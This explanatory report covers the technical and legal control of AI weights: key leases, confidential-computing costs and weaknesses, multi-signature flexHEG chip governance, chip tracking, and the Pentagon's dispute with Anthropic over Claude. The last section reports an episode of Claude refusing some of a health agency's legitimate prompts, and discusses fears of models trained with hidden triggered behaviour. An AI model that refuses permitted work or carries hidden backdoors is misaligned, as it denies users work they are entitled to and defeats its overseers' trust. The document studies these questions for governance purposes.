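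Disabling a model's key at the server does not stop a copy that is already running. In one test in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the developer disables the key and decryption is expected to fail "during boot or startup". A running model already has its weights in memory and won't need the key until somebody restarts it, which could be months on a reliable server. The developer could send a stop signal, but the holder controls the network and could block it. Under a lease, blocking the developer's messages doesn't help the holder, because the model stops unless a renewal arrives.

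How long can the holder of the 140 GB model keep using it after the developer decides not to renew? Let T be the length of the lease, and let m be the time still left on it when the machine fetches the next one. If the developer makes its decision at a random moment, the copy will run for at least m and at most T, and on average for

(T + m)/2

With m = 0, the machine renews at the last moment. The table also shows a machine that renews earlier, with a quarter of the lease left.

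| Use after the developer's refusal | One-day lease | Ninety-day lease |
|---|---|---|
| Longest | 24 hours | 90 days |
| Average, renewing at the last moment | 12 hours | 45 days |
| Shortest, renewing with a quarter left | 6 hours | 22.5 days |
| Average, renewing with a quarter left | 15 hours | about 56 days |

The same figures show how long the holder can keep working if the key server breaks down or a cable is cut. A refusal and an outage have much the same effect on the machine, because in both cases no renewal arrives. The developer can't make a refusal take effect sooner without also giving its customers less time to fix a fault. A half-hour limit like Google's gives the developer almost immediate control, but a hospital that relied on the model would lose access to it soon after its connection failed.

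A 90-day lease would suit an isolated site better than a one-day lease, because somebody would have to carry in a new one about four times a year instead of 365. But a developer that falls out with the site's owner might have to wait three months for the copy to stop working. A connected machine can get the date in a signed message from the developer's server, while an isolated one needs a clock that its owner can't set back. Restarting the isolated machine also mustn't reset the lease.

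A lease limits only what the approved software does. If someone extracts the readable weights on the first day of a 90-day lease, they can keep using them after the lease expires.

### What it costs in speed

The protection used to slow models down noticeably more than it does now. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that confidential mode reduced output by 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, from the Hopper generation that preceded Blackwell. The loss shrank as the GPUs handled more requests at once or longer inputs. The paper also tested Llama 2 models on protected Intel CPUs without a GPU, where output fell by less than 10% on a single processor. But the version with 70 billion weights, the size in the example, needed the memory of two processors and generated text more slowly than an average person reads.

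Asad and Grunseid compared runs on Blackwell with confidential computing on and off, using the same server, disks and GPUs. The server had two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, the same model | About 3% |
| One GPU, standard software sending each operation separately | About 35–39% |
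| Eight GPUs, training | 10–13% |

The GPUs do arithmetic at almost the same speed with protection on or off. Most of the slowdown comes from communication, because the hardware encrypts what passes between the CPU and the GPUs and between GPUs. Each instruction from the CPU took 15.7 microseconds to send with protection on and 3.45 with it off. A model may need a couple of hundred such instructions for each step of generating text, so the delays add up. In an artificial test with about 181 instructions per step, protection increased the time for a step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. When Asad and Grunseid packaged the whole step as a single instruction, the time increased only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

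Packaging doesn't reduce the traffic between GPUs, so training slows down more, as do models spread over more GPUs. The 140 GB model could avoid most of this slowdown by running on one B200, but that would leave only about 43 GB of the GPU's 183 GB of usable memory for everything else, including users' conversations.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they may have a stake in the outcome, but their method is careful and they report the bad results as well as the good ones. Their best figures are also close to the 98% of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure, and did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes. Li and colleagues report a slowdown of just under 1%, but both versions in their comparison ran inside the protected environment, so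 their figure doesn't measure how much the hardware slows a model down.

Loading the model takes longer too. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, CryptoTensors increased the loading time of the model with 32 billion weights from 8 seconds to 112. At a similar rate, the 140 GB file would need four or five minutes. Zhu and colleagues found that their prototype spent more time copying data around in memory than decrypting it, so better software could probably make loading much faster. The holder waits only when the model starts. Once running, the model produced 42.9 tokens a second with CryptoTensors, compared with 43.1 without encryption.

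If a developer only wants customers to run its model, speed is no longer much of a reason not to seal it. The stronger objections are about which attacks the seal can withstand.

### Which holders the seal can stop

NVIDIA's threat model covers anyone who has privileged access to the infrastructure and uses the normal means of control. An administrator can't read the model's memory, a thief can't get readable weights from a stolen disk, and debugging tools don't work on the protected software. Most employees or hackers would try to take a model in these ways, so the protection is worth having.

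Sealing the weights in hardware depends on third parties. Intel or AMD makes the CPU, NVIDIA makes the GPU, and their signatures are the only evidence the developer has that a distant machine is genuine. The security firm Census Labs tested attestation with Intel and NVIDIA hardware and found that the main procedures worked as expected. But it also found that outsiders can't independently verify some of the firmware that everything else depends on, and that the signing process concentrates trust in the vendors. A developer wary of a foreign government might reasonably worry that the government could pressure a chip maker.

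The developer's own software is another weak point. If the program that runs the model has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, the hardware will still protect that program, because it is the version the developer approved. The developer can fix the flaw and stop approving the old version, but a copy already running will keep the old software until it restarts or its lease runs out.

Sealing may also make it harder to stop distillation, which means training another model on this one's answers. Li and colleagues exclude distillation from what their system protects against. When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can look for suspicious patterns in their requests. In NVIDIA's design, the developer doesn't see the requests or the answers, which is a large part of the appeal for customers with private data. The developer could build a limit on the number of answers into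 the approved software, but would have to set it without seeing what people were asking.

Side channels are signs, such as timing or power use, that let an observer work out what a chip is processing. NVIDIA has made some of them harder to use. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers and switches off detailed profiling, which also made its speed harder to measure. But NVIDIA doesn't claim to have closed every side channel, and its threat model excludes them.

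Researchers with physical access to the machine have defeated current protections, and *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) warns that the risk extends to GPUs in confidential mode. NVIDIA does not promise to prevent physical attacks, which its threat model lists as outside the protection of confidential computing. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with "exclusive control" of a model on the customer's premises, where the customer has physical access to the machine. NVIDIA itself says that the biggest risk for model providers is theft of the weights by the owner of the infrastructure.

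The method still works against many holders. A hospital or bank that wants to use a model has little reason to take its server apart, and neither does an established cloud company with a reputation to lose. Their staff would also find it very hard to copy the weights by accident or on impulse. Breaking in would be much harder to explain to a court than copying an unprotected file, and it would strengthen the developer's claim for trade secret misappropriation. Sealed hardware also helps when the holder is honest but has poor security, since a hacker who takes over its network still doesn't get the weights.

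Sealing is much less reliable against a holder with a strong motive, technical skill and plenty of time alone with the machine, such as an intelligence agency or a rival developer that buys a server through another company. One extracted copy is enough to defeat the protection, so the developer's security depends on its least trustworthy customer, even if a thousand others are careful. The developer can reduce the risk by choosing its customers or by putting only older models on their premises. Some engineers want to add an enclosure that erases the keys when someone tries to open it, but for now a determined government that keeps a sealed model in its own building can probably get the weights out.

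## Who may change the rules the hardware enforces

A developer that seals its weights in a customer's server needs the server's chips to keep behaving as they did when they passed attestation. Firmware is the low-level code that manages a chip, and new firmware can change what the chip does. Many chips therefore have secure boot, in which the hardware runs firmware only if it carries the right digital signature, usually the manufacturer's.

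A device's update authority is the party or group whose signature the device requires before it accepts new rules or firmware. This authority decides which changes to the device are legitimate, much as Tether does for the program behind its stablecoin. If the authority signs rules that forbid running a model, and the device will run only under the current rules, the holder can't use the model, even if they own the server and have the encrypted weights on its disk.

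In today's sealed deployments, the developer can veto where its model runs by withholding its key from any chip whose firmware it hasn't approved, but the chip maker still writes and signs that firmware. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, concludes that whoever holds the key that signs a chip's licences "is the governance authority". A regulator, an escrow agent, or representatives of several stakeholders jointly might hold that key, and everyone else in the scheme has to trust them.

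### A second processor in a sealed box

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, is a plan for chips that several governments could share the authority to update, even if they distrust one another. David Dalrymple developed the original concept, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part report on it in 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that puts each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller chip called the guarantee processor.

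The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction, encrypt whatever leaves, and stop the AI chip from working. Its design would be open source so that governments could look for back doors.

The enclosure is meant to stop the holder from cutting out the guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses several ways to build one. For example, a winding conductor embedded in the wall changes its electrical properties if someone drills through it, and a battery can keep the sensors running when the power is off. When the sensors detect tampering, the device wipes the secrets on both chips, including the private key it uses to sign statements about itself. Without that key, it can no longer prove that it is a genuine flexHEG device.

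The device could also destroy the AI chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The guarantee processor can either produce evidence of what the chip has done or enforce a ruleset. A rule might block training runs above a certain size, or stop weights from being transferred to any device outside the scheme. To keep the rules current, the guarantee processor could require new firmware at a regular interval, such as every three months, and block the AI chip if none arrives. An update can also change this interval.

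Petrie and colleagues allow authority over the rules to rest with parties ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. An owner with this authority could still bind itself by adopting a rule that it can't lift before a certain date and letting other parties verify this.

If a quorum of states must sign any rule change, somebody has to write the signers' public keys into each guarantee processor when the factory assembles the device, so the factory could undermine the whole arrangement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose international supervision of production and thorough tests on a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices are compromised and inspectors test one in every thousand devices produced, the chance of testing at least one compromised device is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

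### Three signatures out of five

When new firmware arrives, the device checks each signature on it against its list of authorised public keys. It counts at most one valid signature from each listed key and accepts the update once it has enough, which is the same rule a multisignature wallet uses to approve a transaction.

If five states hold one key each and an update needs three signatures, any of the ten possible groups of three can tighten or loosen the rules, because the device only counts signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest that replacing the whole system could require more signatures than adjusting one number within a set range.

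If a change needs signatures from k of n states, blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals. Here that is three, so no single state or pair of states has a veto. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, but if only two states refuse, the other three can still approve the change.

| Signatures needed | Smallest group that can change the rules | Refusals or lost keys that stop every change |
|---|---|---|
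| 3 of 5 | Three states | Three |
| 4 of 5 | Four states | Two |
| 5 of 5 | All five states | One |

If A, B and C collude, they can sign firmware that slows down the type of chip or model D mainly uses. They can also remove D and E from the list of signers, because an update can change how the device accepts later updates. D and E would still have their chips but would have no legitimate way to regain their votes. The three could presumably also approve firmware that releases sealed weights, so a developer that puts a model on such chips is trusting that no three signers will do so.

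Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, so they prefer to require unanimous agreement among a small set of approvers. That protects each approver from the others, but it makes new restrictions slow to pass, and the approver least worried about a risk decides whether there will be a rule against it. A state that had secretly broken the protection on its own chips could also refuse to sign updates for other states' chips.

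If C, D and E lose their keys or withdraw, A and B can't reach three signatures. They can't lower the threshold either, because that takes an update. If firmware expires after three months, every device locks within three months of its last update.

Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let a smaller group extend the life of the current firmware. If two signatures are enough for an extension, A and B can keep all the chips running, although they can't fix a bug or adopt a new rule. But this creates a loophole while all five states are still present. A, B and C might pass a stricter rule, and D and E could then quietly extend the old firmware and keep using it in some of their own data centres. Their devices would have no way to detect the new rule.

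Requiring three signatures for an extension makes this harder. Three of the five states would have to extend the old rules and three would have to pass the new ones, so at least one state would have to sign both. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting updates. But with a threshold of three, losing three keys again stops every chip. No threshold in this example both keeps the chips running after three keys are lost and forces the two groups to overlap.

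### When the holder refuses an update

If a holder installs firmware with a three-month life on 1 January and three states sign a stricter version on 1 February, the holder can refuse the update and keep running the device under the old rules until 1 April. The guarantee processor then blocks the AI chip until the holder installs the update. Going back to an older version doesn't help, because the device rejects any firmware with a lower version number than the one it has.

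Petrie and Aarne also describe a method in which the device periodically needs a new licence, which specifies the oldest firmware the device may run. The licence can arrive by any route, so someone could carry it into an isolated site or send it through a data diode, a link that lets data in but not out. As with key leases, a shorter licence period makes new rules take effect sooner but gives the holder more work. If the device counted only the time it was running, a holder could leave chips idle and save up permitted use.

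Like key leases, these schemes rely on expiry because a holder can block a stop command. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits through the chip. Each circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, who returns a licence valid only for that number. A circuit without a recent licence disables the logic around it, which spoils the whole computation. A holder would have to defeat circuits throughout the chip rather than a single guarantee processor.

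If the device only produces evidence, updates can be voluntary. A holder can keep running old firmware, but the device's attestations will show the old version, and other parties can decide how to respond.

An operating licence can also treat holders differently, because an authority can refuse to license one company's chips, whereas a ruleset normally applies to everyone equally. If five states must all sign a licence, any one of them can stop a chip by refusing, but if one signature is enough, all five must refuse.

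### Permissions nobody can withdraw

The holder of a licensed chip depends on the authority to keep renewing its permission. Petrie and colleagues describe a safeguard that restricts the authority. Authorities could sign a specific workload as safe, such as running one particular model with certain safeguards, and the chip would then allow it permanently. If the chip's licence lapsed or its full ruleset expired, the chip would fall back to a minimal "baseline ruleset" and still run the approved workload. The baseline could also permit any computation on a small enough group of chips. The authorities couldn't revoke these permissions later, even by a unanimous vote.

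In the example with five states, this would limit the damage from both collusion and lost keys. Three states that took over the update process could deny D and E new models but could not stop models already approved. If three states disappeared, hospitals and companies could keep using the approved models after the firmware expired.

The authority can no longer correct a mistake, and it may learn only after years of use that an approved model is dangerous. The device must also never replace the part of its firmware that protects these permissions, so a security flaw there would be permanent unless holders agreed to a repair. Petrie and Aarne think the right level for a baseline is hard to choose, because a generous one leaves the authority little power to govern and a strict one gives holders little protection. They also doubt that early versions of the technology could support a baseline.

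A simpler limit, a ratchet, lets holders refuse any update and keep their chips running. They will then accept only updates that give them more freedom, so in practice the rules can only loosen. But the authority can't force anyone to install a security fix. Dalrymple originally wanted the chips to reject certain future rules, such as a requirement to report to a government. Petrie and colleagues consider that this would be infeasible at first, since someone would have to define "back door" or "reporting" precisely enough for a chip to detect it.

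### Lending a model to another state

In what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment, a model can run only on approved flexHEG devices and only with the safeguards its developer requires. In the most ambitious use they propose, a state that leads in AI could give a rival state "irrevocable private black box access" to a model, so that the rival has less reason to fear falling behind or to attack first.

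The leading state would encrypt the weights with the public keys of devices it chose in the borrowing state. The guarantee processors there would decrypt the weights inside their enclosures and run the model with its safeguards in place. The borrowing state could ask the model any question without the leading state seeing it, but couldn't read the weights, retrain them, remove the safeguards or pass on a working copy.

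A promise of irrevocable access conflicts with firmware that expires every three months. If the lender can block updates, alone or with allies, it could end the borrower's access by waiting for the chips to lock. To prevent this, the borrower would need the model to be an irrevocably allowed workload, or at least an ally that could extend the firmware without the lender's consent. The lender would then give up the power to shut off that copy, as a developer does when it publishes weights, but would keep the powers to read it, change it and pass it on.

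The lender also takes a large risk by relying on the enclosure, because sealed hardware offers the least protection when the holder is a rival state. Petrie and Aarne think nation-state attackers can probably break today's best enclosures. Until that changes, a lender should assume that the borrower may eventually get the weights.

### Rules for a model and rules for a chip

In controlled deployment, the developer writes rules that are attached to a model. They apply on every approved device that receives the key, but they don't affect anything else those devices do. Google's heartbeat for Gemini is one such existing rule. It can shut down Gemini, but the same GPUs could presumably run something else.

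A rule enforced by a chip applies to whatever the holder runs on it, including other developers' models and work unrelated to AI. When a chip's operating licence expires, a company may be unable to run a model it trained itself. A model's developer has no control over these rules unless the chip recognises the developer's key. The authority that controls the chip's rules can also stop a model that both the developer and the holder want to keep running.

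Someone who extracts readable weights escapes every rule attached to the model, on any machine. A chip that runs only approved models would still reject the stolen copy, but the thief can run it on a chip without that rule. A chip rule would therefore contain leaks only if nearly every chip powerful enough to run the model enforced it.

The transition would take years because, as Gomes points out, data-centre chips already in use will keep working after new ones start to include such mechanisms. Gomes compares it to the phase-out of leaded petrol, in which governments tolerated old products for a time while setting stricter standards for new ones. Some machines would stay offline, so Gomes would have them attest at regular intervals instead of continuously.

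The two kinds of rule can also work together. A flexHEG device could block the transfer of a model to any chip that can't prove its firmware is recent enough. The developer could then use access to its model as an incentive for holders to accept the chip's rules.

### What engineers have built

Much of flexHEG is still a design. The parts that companies sell today come mainly from confidential computing: secure boot, attestation, and encrypted memory on CPUs and GPUs. These let a developer impose rules on its own model, though NVIDIA acknowledges weaknesses to physical attack. They don't give several governments joint authority over a chip's firmware.

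Tamper-responsive enclosures exist for small security devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and an attacker could get in through the coolant pipes or air vents used to remove it. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that measured a chip's power use, but a full system would also need the enclosure, an auditable guarantee processor and software that can recognise forbidden workloads.

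Petrie and Aarne proposed a $10 million to $100 million programme to develop these parts, which could be deployed in two to four years if they proved easy to add to existing machines. If chip makers had to build them into new designs, the new chips would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier of AI development. Petrie and Aarne aimed to have the parts ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very optimistic.

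Operating licences are closer to existing products. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already have. The paper also found that nobody had produced a detailed design for a system that requires several independent jurisdictions to agree before disabling a chip. Petrie and Aarne's code for counting signatures is only a couple of dozen lines long. It is harder to decide which governments get keys, how they should protect them, and how to show that the factory can be trusted.

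### Location checks in American law

American policy has concentrated on locating chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to catch the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows chips to be tracked through facility inspections, company attestations, or signals from the chips themselves.

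The third way relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. If the reply comes back within one millisecond, the chip can't be more than about 150 kilometres away. A chip can seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but it can't seem nearer unless someone has extracted its key and is answering from another machine.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Act was not yet law then. If Congress passes it, the Commerce Department must require either location tracking for exported AI chips or monitoring of their inventories. Tracking a chip doesn't stop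 it from working, and it doesn't reveal which model the chip is running or whether that model is stolen.

The United States also has a new licence requirement, but the chip doesn't enforce it, so a data centre's GPUs will keep running even if its operator ignores the rule. Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to supply more than a certain amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, gives the limit as 12 million points of processing performance. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

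NVIDIA has moved ahead of the Act. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that rent out its GPUs) outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses server data and message travel times to assess whether chips are where they should be. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). NVIDIA will also send inspectors to sites (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

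NVIDIA has not given a start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to detect a server's move from Malaysia to China, but not a move across a city.

NVIDIA's leverage over a company that refuses is commercial, because NVIDIA decides who gets scarce GPUs. It reportedly asks neoclouds for their customer lists before allocating GPUs to them.

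### NVIDIA's case against an off-switch

NVIDIA has opposed remote shut-off much more firmly than it has opposed location checks. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and back doors would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. Reber cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip that was designed to give the US government access and turned out to have security flaws. He considers features that find or wipe a lost phone different because the phone's owner controls them.

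Supporters of chip security rules reply partly that the industry exaggerates the difficulty. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says that NVIDIA's representatives reacted differently in private: "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation. Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's claim for at least rough location tracking, but neither his account nor the software shows that a remote off-switch would be safe.

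The flexHEG designers reply more directly that an expiring licence needs no secret command, that independent experts can inspect an open design, and that a quorum prevents any single government or company from shutting off a chip. NVIDIA already holds much of the power it warns about, because its signature makes new firmware legitimate. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update may be able to add a licence requirement to existing chips, with the manufacturer's help.

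NVIDIA still has a point, because expiry makes an attack on the update authority more dangerous. Today a holder that distrusts new firmware can usually decline to install it. If the chip stops working without regular approval, the holder has to accept whatever the authority signs or lose the use of the machine. A quorum protects against one stolen key, but not against a flaw in the firmware that all the chips run. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that such a flaw could let an attacker compromise a large number of devices very quickly.

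*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the main objection to remote disabling as political rather than technical, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over their computers. A data centre in Malaysia that installs Fleet Intelligence lets an American company check where its chips are. If the chips required an operating licence signed in Washington, the data centre would need American permission every few months to keep them running.

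## Checking a claim of control: Claude on the Pentagon's networks

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Claude from its systems, partly because it feared that Anthropic, the model's American supplier, could disable or alter it in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied under oath that it had no means of doing so. Two federal courts have ruled on the dispute and reached opposite results, but they disagree less about who controls Claude than those results suggest.

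### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security work and delivers through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

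For a long time the department didn't treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

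Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. (Lin later observed that the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, not as a threat to it.) Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

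The formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designation under section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces before Lin in California. The other designation was under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). A company excluded under FASCSA can go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026), so two courts considered the dispute.

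### The department's fear and Anthropic's sworn answer

In the California case, the department's reasoning came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company might disable Claude, or change its behaviour during an operation, if it thought the department had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or back doors.

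Michael's later declarations explained two of the memo's complaints. At a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Separately, an Anthropic executive talking with a software vendor had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Neither complaint describes a technical power. If the department had crossed a red line without calling, it might have breached the contract, but Claude would have kept working.

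Anthropic filed declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. They gave Lin this account of the deployed models:

- Anthropic provides the model to the department or one of its main contractors, and its role in the deployment ends there.
- The model is static, so it can't degrade or change on its own.
- Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down, and can't see what the department asks it.
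- Claude Gov has a safeguard that gives prompts a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard can't block a prompt or change an answer.
- Anthropic can't patch a model as a software company patches a program. It has to train a new one, which replaces the old one only after the department and the cloud providers have tested it.

The government produced no evidence against any of this. On 17 March Michael still declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. In his next declaration, a week later, he left out that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the time both sides asked Lin for a final judgment, the government was writing that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

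In court, a claim is undisputed if the other side offered no contrary evidence, even if no independent engineer has inspected the machines. The declarations came from a company with billions of dollars at stake. But the department and its contractors had the machines, so they were best placed to find a remote login or an unexplained connection. Michael mentioned that the department was auditing Anthropic's technology for malicious intrusions, and the government never claimed that the audit had found one. This makes Anthropic's account much more convincing than it would be with the declarations alone.

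### The seven powers over the department's copy

A government would have all seven powers over a copy on its own isolated network if the copy were not encrypted against the government's staff. The department's copies of Claude differ slightly, because the department reaches the model through contractors and cloud providers. The table applies the seven powers to those copies, using the facts in Lin's order.

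| Power | Anthropic | The department and its suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Store | No, after handing the model over | Yes |
| Read | No | The order doesn't say who can |
| Run | No | Yes |
| Change | No | They can replace the model; the order doesn't say whether they can retrain it |
| Pass on | No | The order doesn't say |
| Shut off | No | Yes |
| Approve new versions | Trains and offers them | They test them, and the department decides when to deploy them |

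The gaps are all in the right-hand column. The court needed to know what Anthropic could do, so it had little reason to establish other facts, such as whether a cloud company's engineers can read the weights. A department that wanted to know who controls its copy would also have to ask about its other suppliers.

The government gave the only orders to switch Claude off. In March the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. At the same time, Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. This suggests that the department still needed something from the company, although a static model would have kept running without Anthropic's help. The department may have needed support, new versions, or the legal right to use the copies it had.

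### Now, before delivery and next time

The seven powers cover only what someone can do to an existing copy. By the summer, the government was worried mostly about what Anthropic might put into a model before handing it over. A developer can influence a customer's use of a model in three ways, and each takes different evidence to check.

**Influence over the running copy** means stopping, altering or watching a model that is already in service. The developer needs some means of doing this, such as a login, a stop command, an expiring key or a cooperative partner who runs the machine. Google's heartbeat gives it this influence over Gemini on customers' premises. On the evidence before Lin, Anthropic has no such influence over Claude on the department's systems.

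**Influence through training** is already in the weights when the customer receives them, so the developer needs no connection. All developers have this influence, since training is how they make a model do anything. It can be open. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and no evidence before Lin suggested that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously. A developer could also hide such behaviour, for example by training a model to give slightly wrong answers whenever a prompt mentions a particular weapon.

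Anthropic's statement that Claude is static addresses concerns about drift, but it doesn't rule out hidden behaviour. A model that never changes can still respond differently next year if next year's prompts contain a date or code name that triggers such behaviour.

A developer has **influence over the next version** because it chooses what to train and whether to offer it. The customer can refuse a new model and keep the old one, though the old one will gradually fall behind. Anthropic has this influence over the department, as does every other supplier of closed models. The influence takes effect only when the department installs a new version, so the department has time to inspect it first.

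The usage policy is not a fourth kind of control. Lin called it a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, also described the company as reserving a private veto. A veto normally lets its holder stop something, whereas the policy only gave Anthropic grounds to complain, or perhaps to sue, if it learned of a violation.

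### Lin's ruling in California

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism of the government, and had violated the company's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation was arbitrary and exceeded what the statute allowed.

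The facts about control mattered most to the due process claim. Michael's memo was based on a misunderstanding of how the technology works, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if anyone had asked. Lin wrote that the government had conceded the point by dropping it.

The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might deliver "poisoned" models, new versions whose behaviour the company had secretly changed to reflect its own moral judgments. At a July hearing, which the legal site Lawfare covered live, the government also raised the possibility that Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into the product.

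Lin responded that the department and the cloud providers test each model before they deploy it. They use prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the model's answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Lin added that the government had no evidence that these tests were inadequate. Future models weren't an urgent concern, because the department controls when to deploy them. Many other suppliers could also hide something in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed only in that the department no longer trusted it, and Lin found that this distrust came from the company's public statements.

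The government's argument also weakened its own case for the contract clause. The government told Lin that Anthropic could alter a model in advance, whatever rights the contract gave the department. If so, accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed the danger, and any supplier that signed the clause could do the same.

Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as aimed at hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She left the department free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier in the ordinary way.

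### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and Henderson's dissent

The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude's continued integration into its systems.

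The central finding was that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The fear was that Claude would then not perform national security tasks that the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract. A developer designs a model before delivering it, so this fear doesn't depend on the developer having any access to the running copy.

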